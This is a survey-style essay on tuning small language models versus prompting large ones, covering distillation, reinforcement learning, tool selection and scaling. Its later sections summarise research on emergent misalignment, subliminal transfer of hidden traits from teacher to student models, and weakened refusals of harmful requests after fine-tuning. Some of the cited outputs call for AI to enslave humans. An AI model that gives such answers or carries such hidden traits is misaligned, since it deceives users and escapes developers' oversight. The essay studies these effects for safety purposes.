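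An older specialized model can also stay ahead of a newer general one for years. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compared two small encoders at classifying terrorist attacks. ConfliBERT was pretrained on texts about armed conflict. ModernBERT is a newer general model with far more pretraining, which Meher fine-tuned on attacks from before 2017. On later attacks, ConfliBERT was right 79.3% of the time and ModernBERT 75.5%.

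Meher attributes the gap mainly to rare types of attack, such as hijackings, and argues that specialized pretraining becomes less valuable as general models improve. But these rare types make up less than 2% of the test incidents, so the general model must also have made more errors on other incidents to produce a gap of almost 4 points.

Thomson Reuters, the legal information and news company, has tried to keep up with frontier models by training an open-weight model further. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-397B, which they consider comparable to the frontier models of November 2025, and updated all its weights, with an emphasis on law, tax and journalism. The model's average score across 24 tests rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, one point below Claude Opus 4.8. It outscored several newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2, both from June 2026, so the gain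 from training was equivalent to up to seven months of progress.

That average somewhat overstates the model's performance. About a third of the gain came from a single test of political neutrality, on which its score rose from 51.5% to 97.3%. Without that test, Thomson's lead over Kimi K3 shrinks from almost 3 points to a tenth of a point. Thomson's coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%. The comparison also leaves out Gemini 4 and GPT-6 Astra, which lead the laboratory benchmark.

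Thomson is a large model, so its results are only indirect evidence about small ones. The company's 35-billion-parameter version improved about half as much as the large model, from 71.7% to 74.6%. The large model's final training run cost under $450,000, but all development cost about $40 million, most of it for research and infrastructure that the company can reuse. The company can also apply its data and methods to newer open-weight models, so they may stay useful after any particular model is replaced.

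The shop's labeled complaints have the same advantage. Each time the shop considers replacing or retraining its specialist, it can test the newest large model on the same held-out complaints with a freshly optimized prompt. Small specialists are likely to lose their lead first on skills that every developer wants to improve, such as following checkable constraints. A lead based on the shop's private rules should last longer, because new general models won't have access to those rules unless the shop puts them in the prompt.

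### Conditions favoring each approach

The table lists the conditions that matter most to the choice, including cost and speed. Few jobs will fit entirely in one column, and a system can combine the two approaches by sending only its hard cases to the large model.

| Condition | Favors tuning a small model | Favors prompting a larger one |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One narrow skill with a fixed form of answer | Several skills at once, or open-ended questions |
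| Knowledge | The input contains nearly everything needed | The model must recall facts or reason from supplied documents |
| Standard | Clear from past decisions but hard to write down | Easy to state in a prompt |
| Labeled examples | Hundreds or thousands, with reliable labels | Few, or with unreliable labels |
| Inputs | Similar to the training data | Varied, changing or chosen by an adversary |
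| Rules | Stable | Likely to change before retraining is possible |
| Volume and speed | Many calls, or very fast answers needed | Too few calls to recover the cost of tuning |
| Test results | Beats the newest large model with an optimized prompt | Beats only an older model or a basic prompt |

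## Can small models be trained to reason and act?

Small models have become much better at hard mathematics and programming since 2025, even though these tasks seem to need a large model. A competition mathematics problem can take dozens of steps, compared with one for deciding which department should handle a complaint, and a single mistake usually spoils the answer. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning with checkable answers and from distillation from larger models that write out their reasoning.

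### Learning from checkable answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek described an influential form of this reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A base model with 671 billion parameters attempted each question 16 times, writing out its reasoning before each answer. A program rewarded attempts for correct final answers or code that passed test cases, and for following the required format. The quality of the reasoning did not affect the score.

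The training method, GRPO, scored each attempt relative to all 16:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, no attempt is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the question.

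This raised the large model's score on AIME 2024, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers, from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had first tried a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME. One likely reason is that weak models rarely succeed by chance. If a model solves a question with probability $p$, all 16 attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^{16}$, which is 3% when $p$ is 20% and 85% when $p$ is 1%.

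### Copying a larger model's reasoning

Distillation avoids this problem by supplying the solutions. A large model writes out its reasoning on many questions, the developers discard the solutions that reach wrong answers, and the small model trains on the rest. The small model learns from every step of a solution, whereas a reward indicates only whether the whole attempt succeeded.

DeepSeek trained six smaller models on 800,000 examples produced with R1, its finished reasoning model. The table gives scores in percent for three of them. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. The last row shows the 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning instead of distillation.

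| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Distilled from R1, 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled from R1, 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled from R1, 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32B | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at competition mathematics but lost to both on the other two tests. Neither of those models had this kind of reasoning training. R1 did, and it scored 79.8% on AIME, well ahead of all its students. As with InstructGPT, the small models beat larger ones that lacked training that soon became standard.

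### Style without the facts

Two years earlier, the well-known paper *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) had cast doubt on distillation. The researchers trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, many of them from conversations that users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before this training. Adding more of ChatGPT's answers didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

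When asked how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on an older one, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely inaccurate. Raters without expert knowledge can easily miss such errors, so a high win rate is weak evidence that a distilled model is accurate.

Narrow imitation worked much better. After training on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of one trivia test, the small models came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. The training probably brought out facts they had already learned in pretraining.

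The gains of R1's students can't be a matter of style, since a program can check a competition answer. Gudibande and colleagues had written in 2023 that closing the gap would take an unwieldy amount of imitation data or more capable base models. DeepSeek used far more examples than their study did, and better base models. Even at 1,000 tokens each, its 800,000 examples would contain more than five times the text in the study's largest dataset, and they included worked reasoning. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students also started from models built for mathematics.

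Their finding about facts has held up better. On GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 16 points below GPT-4o.

### A 3-billion-parameter model in 2026

The most striking result of 2026 for a model this small comes from *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo. The researchers started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming. "Strong teacher models", as the paper calls them, wrote several solutions to each problem and, for newly invented problems, also supplied the reference answer by majority vote. The researchers filtered these solutions and trained the model on them. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, giving the most weight to problems the model solved about half the time. Next, they trained the model on its own best solutions,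 and a last round of reinforcement learning taught it to follow instructions.

The table compares its scores, in percent, with the best large model in the paper's comparison.

| Test | VibeThinker-3B | Best large model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 94.3 | GLM-5: 95.8 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (harder mathematics) | 76.4 | Qwen3.6 Plus: 83.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.2 | Gemini 3 Pro: 87.4 |
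| OJBench (harder programming) | 38.6 | Gemini 3 Pro: 58.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 70.2 | Gemini 3 Pro: 91.9 |

Xu and colleagues describe this as frontier-level performance on checkable tasks. That is fair for AIME, where even the strongest models of December 2026 could lead by at most 5.7 points. But scores on AIME are already close to the maximum, so a small gap there is weak evidence about harder problems. On OJBench, where a program can also check the answers, the small model was 20 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, which is no longer a frontier model.

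The paper proposes that a small model can hold reasoning skill in compressed form, whereas broad knowledge needs many parameters. VibeThinker's GPQA score fits this explanation, but size can't be the only reason for the score, because Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model only slightly larger, scored 76.2%. VibeThinker's developers had concentrated on other skills and started from an older model.

VibeThinker's programming results are also unlikely to come from memorized test questions. On 32 problems from LeetCode contests held in April and May 2026, 123 of its 128 attempts passed. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all 128 and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 111. VibeThinker can still follow constraints, scoring 74.5% on IFBench, about nine points below the leading model.

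Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) rated Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model, the most intelligent under 10 billion parameters in March 2026, with 32 points on its index of overall ability. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 27. Both generated more than 200 million tokens to complete the tests, and such long reasoning reduces a small model's cost advantage. VibeThinker, for example, reached 97.1% on AIME 2026 by attempting each problem 32 times and checking its own claims. Those 32 attempts take about as much computation as one equally long attempt by a model with 96 billion parameters.

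Training such a model is cheap if someone else has paid to train the teacher. According to *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025), post-training VibeThinker's 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor took 3,900 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and cost $7,800. R1's post-training cost $294,000. At the chip's top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, 3,900 hours comes to 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a twentieth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. The actual amount was surely lower, because chips seldom run at full speed. These figures leave out the base model's pretraining and the training of any teacher.

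### Choosing tools

An AI agent acts by calling software tools, for example to search for flights or send an email. When there are thousands of tools, their descriptions do not all fit in a prompt, so a model first has to find the ones it needs. Zhou, Magesh and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to find the right tools in a collection of 1,419 (*Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, 2026).

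The model splits a request into steps, such as booking a flight and finding a hotel. For each step, a keyword search returns up to 15 candidate tools, and the model picks one. Llama 4 Maverick, a large model from Meta, wrote the examples for a first round of supervised training. Reinforcement learning followed, with separate rewards for planning the steps and choosing the tools. A plan scored well if the search for each step ranked a different needed tool near the top. A tool choice earned a reward only if it was exactly right.

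The researchers counted a request as a success only if the model chose all the needed tools and no others. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter model with Maverick, using the best of several prompting methods for Maverick on each test.

| Tool collection | Tuned 8B (%) | Prompted Maverick (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3, used in training | 41.5 | 30.6 |
| ToolBench G2, mostly different tools | 25.8 | 20.8 |
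| Gorilla, one tool per request | 29.9 | 16.0 |
| CRAFT, one tool per request | 69.0 | 47.9 |
| TaskBench, new subjects and several tools | 72.8 | 80.6 |

Even the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat Maverick on the first collection, scoring 37.6%. The skill carried over to new tools surprisingly well, except on TaskBench. Zhou and colleagues conclude from this exception that splitting a request into steps takes some knowledge of the subject.

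Maverick is a capable model but not a frontier one. It has about 400 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at a time, and Meta released it in April 2025, eighteen months before the study. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested models on building automated workflows for businesses and found that Maverick's workflows matched users' intentions best. Yet the tool-selection systems that Zhou and colleagues want to replace run on models such as Claude and ChatGPT, and beating Maverick does not show that an 8-billion-parameter model could beat those. With the study's own step-by-step method, Maverick scored only 10.1%, half the score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen before any training.

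Maverick also helped decide which tools counted as needed in both the training and test data. The tuned models could learn the patterns in these labels from thousands of examples, while the prompted Maverick saw only a few. This may explain part of the gap, because choosing even one extra tool counts as a failure on the test.

*Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) found no such advantage for a tuned 4-billion-parameter model that chose tools for a separate agent. Tuning raised the model's success at finding every needed tool for reworded requests from 87% to 96%. But the agent completed 93.2% of its tasks with the tuned model's help and 96.6% with a prompted Qwen model's, a difference of about four tasks out of 118 that the paper attributes to noise. The tuned model was also slower, taking 1.6 seconds for 30 candidate tools, while prompted models with 26 to 27 billion parameters took less than a second.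 In both studies the small model only chose the tools, so neither tests whether it could carry out a long task by itself.

### How much depends on a large teacher

DeepSeek's experiments suggest that small models reason much better when they learn from a large one, so large models may still be needed to train them. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 26 points higher on AIME than one of the same size trained with over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical, but that going beyond current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

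However, a small model can make some progress without a reasoning teacher. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model released before the first reasoning models, so that it could not have been trained on their solutions. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, more than twice GPT-4o's score. The comparable model trained on R1's outputs scored 55.5%, though it started from a newer base model.

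The teacher doesn't have to be enormous either. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model teaches students of 1.7 and 4 billion to solve mathematics problems with the help of code. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, went further and used an 8-billion-parameter specialist to teach another model of the same size. They tuned the specialist on questions with known answers, had it write out reasoning, and kept only the reasoning that reached the right answer. The students' strengths and weaknesses closely followed their teachers', including losses of general ability. (Whether students also inherit less visible traits matters for safety.)

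A collection of correct answers can therefore partly replace a large teacher model. This works best when people have already solved the problems or a program can check the answers, and when the small model succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts. Harder problems still require someone or something to produce the first good solutions, and so far large models have produced most of them. The small models' results show that a few billion parameters can hold a great deal of reasoning skill, but not that developers could have discovered that skill using only small models.

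This dependence also causes a policy dispute. A company that has paid for a large model sells access to its answers, and a competitor can collect those answers and train on them. Gudibande and colleagues describe the reasons for doing so as ranging from benign to illegal, and they include academic research, launching a rival service and speeding up malicious projects. DeepSeek, which published R1's weights and its distilled models, presents distillation as a way to spread the benefits of AI to people who cannot afford the computing power, and a single training run can do this while also helping to launch a rival service.

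### When cheap models catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that "meek" models, meaning those trained on a small, fixed budget, will eventually come close to the best models. Meek models are usually small, but they don't have to be.

Their argument starts from a scaling law, $L = AC^{-\alpha} + L_0$, in which the prediction error $L$ falls toward a floor $L_0$ as training compute $C$ grows. Better chips and algorithms increase what a fixed budget buys by a factor $s$ each year. The leading companies also increase their spending by a factor $i$ each year. If both sides start with compute $C_0$, the gap in prediction error after $t$ years is

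$$\Delta L = AC_0^{-\alpha}\left[s^{-\alpha t} - (s\,i)^{-\alpha t}\right]$$

Both terms in the brackets shrink toward zero, so the gap first grows and then closes. With the paper's figures ($s \approx 3.9$, $i \approx 3.6$, $\alpha = 0.155$ and a budget of $1,000), the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 by year ten and 0.01 by year twenty. With an older estimate of $\alpha$, it peaks after about ten years.

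The evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models at a fixed low price were catching up with the best overall. When they compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed constant or growing, though they consider those data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things that human text does not contain.

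A small gap in prediction error may still mean a large gap in what a model can do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, shows that whether the gap closes as compute $C$ grows depends on the measure. If the measure has an upper limit and never falls as compute grows, the gap closes because the two models approach the same value. If it has no upper limit, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, which is extremely slow (the proof also assumes that growth is reasonably smooth).

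The boundary follows from taking logarithms of exponential growth. Suppose one model's compute $C$ grows as $a^t$ and the other's as $b^t$, with $b$ larger. Their logarithms are $t\log a$ and $t\log b$, and the difference between these grows every year. Taking the logarithm again gives a constant difference of $\log(\log b/\log a)$. The gap therefore stays fixed on a measure that grows in proportion to $\log\log C$ and widens on one that grows faster.

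Accuracy on a single step is a bounded measure, because it can't exceed 100%. The number of steps a model can complete in a row is unbounded. If each step fails independently with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the longest task that a model finishes half the time has about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. Suppose the cheap model's error rate falls tenfold in each period and the frontier model's falls a hundredfold.

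| | Cheap model | Frontier model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per step, first period | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| Accuracy per step, second period | 99.9% | 99.999% | 0.1 points |
| Steps in a row, first period | 69 | 693 | 624 |
| Steps in a row, second period | 693 | 69,315 | 68,622 |

The cheap model has almost caught up in accuracy per step but has fallen much further behind in the length of task it can finish. Both results describe the same two models, so neither measure is wrong. Fogelson and colleagues say the right one depends on what people value, and that even a tiny lead can be decisive in a winner-takes-all contest, such as bidding for a contract.

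These claims are about the long run and assume that everyone eventually benefits from better algorithms. Distillation is one way for progress to spread, and companies can slow that spread by keeping their methods secret. The gap on a bounded measure can also widen for years before it closes.

Sorting the shop's complaints is a bounded task, because once a small model sends 99% of them to the right department, a larger model can improve on it by at most one percentage point. An agent that investigates disputed refunds over hundreds of steps has more room to improve, because each gain in reliability lets it take on longer cases. Likewise, if a harm depends on reaching a fixed level of skill, such as reliably guiding a novice through a dangerous procedure, cheap models will probably reach that level some years after frontier models do.

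## Does the pattern favor a safety strategy built on tuning?

Of three safety arguments based on people preferring a small tuned model to a much larger one, the one about testing has the best evidence. If tuning can improve a model so much, safety tests that only prompt the model will miss part of what it can do. The other two arguments are more hopeful but have less evidence. One is that commercial pressure will lead developers to invest in alignment, since tuning shapes how a model behaves. The other is that many narrow systems would be safer than one general system, since very capable models may bring new dangers.

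### Does alignment pay?

The commercial argument has four premises. Users prefer a tuned model to a much larger untuned one. Tuning takes far less compute than pretraining (less than 2% as much for the largest InstructGPT model). Developers spend money where it satisfies customers most cheaply. Finally, a model that satisfies its users is a safer model. If all four are true, developers will make their models safer out of self-interest.

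The last premise is the weakest. When Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT to be respectful, it wrote less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that instruction, it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when they asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic. Training had made the model better at doing what the prompt requested, so its safety depended on the request. On the same test, the version with supervised training alone was the least toxic, but labelers liked it least, possibly because its answers were very short or garbled.

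A model also affects people who did not choose it. A company may want a chatbot that keeps visitors on its site as long as possible, which may not be good for them. Users themselves may prefer flattery, as Cheng and colleagues found. People who receive a well-written scam are not asked to rate the model that wrote it.

Customers want some of the same things as safety researchers. A business will pay for a model that invents fewer facts and respects explicit limits, and InstructGPT improved on both. But commercial demand gives developers a reason to fix only the failures that customers notice and mind. It does little about rare failures, or about systems whose judges can't evaluate their work. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not directly address the problems of aligning superhuman systems.

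Even if tuning made models safer, it might not reduce the incentive to build larger ones. Suppose a developer earns $vC^a$ from a model pretrained with compute $C$, where $a$ is between 0 and 1 and $v$ reflects how much of the model's ability customers can actually use. If each unit of compute costs $k$, profit is highest at

$$C^* = \left(\frac{av}{k}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

If tuning doubles $v$ and $a$ is 0.5, the most profitable amount of pretraining compute quadruples. In this case tuning makes size more valuable, which fits the finding that labelers liked the largest InstructGPT best. On a task like sorting complaints, tuning can make size less valuable, because once a small tuned model does the job, the shop has no reason to pay for a larger one. Tuning may therefore move narrow work to small models while giving the developers of general assistants more reason to scale up.

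### Many narrow systems or one general one

The best-known case for narrow systems is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler objected that researchers usually pictured advanced AI as a single rational agent pursuing its own goals. He started instead from the fact that people produce AI systems through research and development, and that those systems perform tasks. Research and development itself consists of tasks that AI can increasingly automate. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a 2019 workshop, Drexler concluded that automated development of new services would amount to general intelligence, without any one system having to be a general agent.

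Sotala (2020), in a glossary entry for the AI Alignment Forum, defines a service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time." By this definition, a superhuman translator is a service, even though it needs detailed knowledge of engineering, history and many other subjects. It is narrow because its job and resources are limited.

Drexler wrote four years later that his model fit current AI quite well, even though language models had turned out very different from what he expected. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* also recommends building AI agents largely from small specialist models, but mainly because they are cheap and suit narrow jobs.

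A safety strategy based on tuning assumes that bounded systems can do little harm outside their tasks, that a collection of them can replace a general system, and that tuning a small model produces a bounded system. Replacing a general system looks feasible for classification and extraction but much less so for open-ended work. There will also be demand for general agents, because someone who wants to get rich would rather have a system that finds its own ways to make money than one that processes invoices.

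How much safety a collection of specialists adds depends on whether its members fail independently. Suppose a general system has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that could cause harm $H$. Ten specialists replace it, each with the same 5% chance of a flaw and able to cause a tenth of the harm. The expected harm is still $0.05H$. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one specialist is flawed rises to 40%, but the chance that all ten are flawed falls to $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. Specialists that come from the same base model, or learned from the same teacher, may share a flaw. If they always share it, the chance of total failure is 5% again.

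### When narrow training has broad effects

Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more broadly, is evidence against the assumption that tuning produces a bounded system. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained undisclosed security flaws. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before tuning. Some answers called for AI to enslave humans.

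Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers. A model trained on answers that seem meant to deceive users may also deceive them in other contexts.

The 20% figure probably overstates how often this happens. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original researchers picked those eight questions partly because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

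### Are small models less prone to it?

The evidence on size is inconsistent. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment about 50% of the time in GPT-4.1 but almost never in weaker models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Schreiber and Goldstein tuned each of 12 open models on insecure code twice. Only two, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, showed the effect both times, and three others showed it once. With GPT-4o included at its estimated size, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, so size accounts for a little under half of the variation.

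Other training data affects small models too, so small specialists can't be assumed safe. Betley and colleagues cite 2025 work by Turner and others, who fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the rate rose with size in two of the three model families. Schreiber and Goldstein cite medical experiments by Chua and colleagues (2025), in which the rate was about 42% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and between 0 and 9% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

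Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each kind they calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the rates of the behavior before and after tuning. A rise from 20% to 40% gives 0.25, because the rate has gone a quarter of the way to its maximum. The researchers excluded test questions on the subject of the training data. The table gives averages over all the datasets, with the change in scores on three tests of general ability.

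| Model | Parameters | Increase in bad behavior (Δ) | Change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Ministral 3 | 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 | 32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |

Model size barely predicts these results (the rank correlation is about −0.1). The two newest models did best, but Qwen3.8's score may be due to an unusual design in which LoRA reaches the attention mechanism in only a quarter of the layers. Some of Ministral's bad answers may come from lost ability. Each model was tuned once per dataset, so another run might change the models' ranking.

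The choice of training data explains part of the disagreement between the studies. After training on insecure code, the models in the table gave essentially no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, matching Schreiber and Goldstein's results for models of this size. Other datasets had much larger effects, so a developer should not assume that a model is too small to be affected.

### How robust is emergent misalignment?

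Some of the measurements depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and more training on risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

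Tuning on harmless data can also produce answers that count as misaligned. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tuned models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on crude humor about bodily functions. An AI judge rated 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned, about the same as the 4% other researchers had reported for insecure code. This might mean that harmless tuning is risky, or that the standard test picks up odd answers as well as dangerous ones. Somewhat reassuringly, Domingues and colleagues found that training on good answers to the same prompts caused almost no increase in bad behavior.

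Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early is a remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, they found an earlier copy that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no statistically significant misalignment, though this test could miss a small effect. Betley and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model kept improving at the task while its misalignment grew, and they doubt that early stopping is enough.

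Correct labels on ordinary complaints are probably low-risk training data for the shop. Training a model on replies that mislead customers about their refund rights would be riskier, because the model might learn to be deceptive in general. The shop could test for this with questions unrelated to refunds.

### Traits inherited from a teacher

Many small specialist models learn from a larger model's outputs, and they can pick up more than the intended skill. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists, which contained only numbers. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. The researchers call this subliminal learning.

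Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure code, which made it misaligned, then trained a student on numbers the teacher generated, leaving out those with bad associations, such as 666. About 10% of the student's answers were still misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for students of normal teachers. When the training data was correct solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the two rates were 8% and less than 1%. The animal preferences did not transfer when the researchers put the data in a prompt, so prompting seems to avoid this risk.

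A short calculation shows why it happens. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Its outputs on any given inputs change by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Therefore

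$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are about, except in the rare case where the product is zero. This guarantee does not hold if the two models start with different weights, because their outputs then also differ for reasons unrelated to $\Delta_T$.

This lowers the risk when a small model learns from a much larger teacher, since the two seldom share a base model. Cloud and colleagues found transfer between different models only for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly have the same starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between a Qwen and an OLMo model.

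The protection may be incomplete. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with very small base models. In 97% of trials where teacher and student were the same model, the student gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did. The median increase in those trials was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in size (160 and 410 million parameters), the student exceeded every control in 18% of trials, and the median increase was about 2 points.

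Models also differ in how easily they pick up traits. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) found a strong effect in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a weaker one in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma, and almost none in an 8-billion-parameter Ministral. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored Donald Trump, the Qwen model named him as its favorite politician about 78% of the time, versus 0.06% for the control.

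Companies that train each version of a model on the outputs of an earlier one are probably the most exposed. Reading the data will not reveal a hidden trait, so Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking where models and data come from. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes looking at the student's weights instead. Students trained on different datasets from the same teacher change in different ways, but the small change that carries the trait is nearly identical each time. Comparing the students could therefore reveal a trait that nobody thought to test for.

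### When distilling refusals made models less safe

Even distillation intended to make a model safer can make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted small models to refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. They collected OpenAI o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three small models on them. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses on a separate test, where o1-mini scored 3.1%.

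| Model | Before training | Trained on all of o1-mini's responses | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Llama's increase was small enough to be chance, but the other two models' increases were not. About a third of o1-mini's responses were borderline cases, such as careful discussions of a sensitive historical subject. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the small models learned to engage with such requests without learning where o1-mini would stop. Removing these responses made two of the models safer than they were originally, but Gemma was still less safe. All three also lost accuracy in mathematics.

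Three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters also became less safe, by 1 to 8 points, so small size does not fully explain the problem. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests even when the new data is harmless. A company that replaces one well-tested general model with twenty tuned ones therefore needs to retest all twenty for safety.

### Small classifiers as safeguards

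The case for narrow systems is much stronger when their output is narrow too. A classifier that screens requests or answers for a larger model can only return a label or a probability. Bad training might make it let harmful content through, but it can't write that content. The shop's complaint sorter is similarly limited if the software accepts only department names from it. A tuned chatbot can still write open-ended text, even if it was trained on only a few subjects.

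Small models also suit screening, because a safeguard has to check every message quickly. Airbnb's rule checker was fast enough to run before content appeared on the site. The *BabelSafe* model was as accurate on rules added later as on its original ones.

A highly accurate classifier can still raise many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of a million daily requests are harmful, and a small model catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags about 10,100 requests, of which only 95 are harmful. Blocking them all would refuse about 10,000 harmless requests a day. But the developer could afford to have a larger model check the flagged requests, since they are only about 1% of the total.

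Attackers will look for the 5% that the classifier misses, as they would with a phishing filter, so its results on ordinary traffic may overstate how well it works against them. A safeguard classifier also works alongside a general model, so its success is a reason to add narrow systems to general ones, but little evidence that they could replace them.

### Testing what a model could do after tuning

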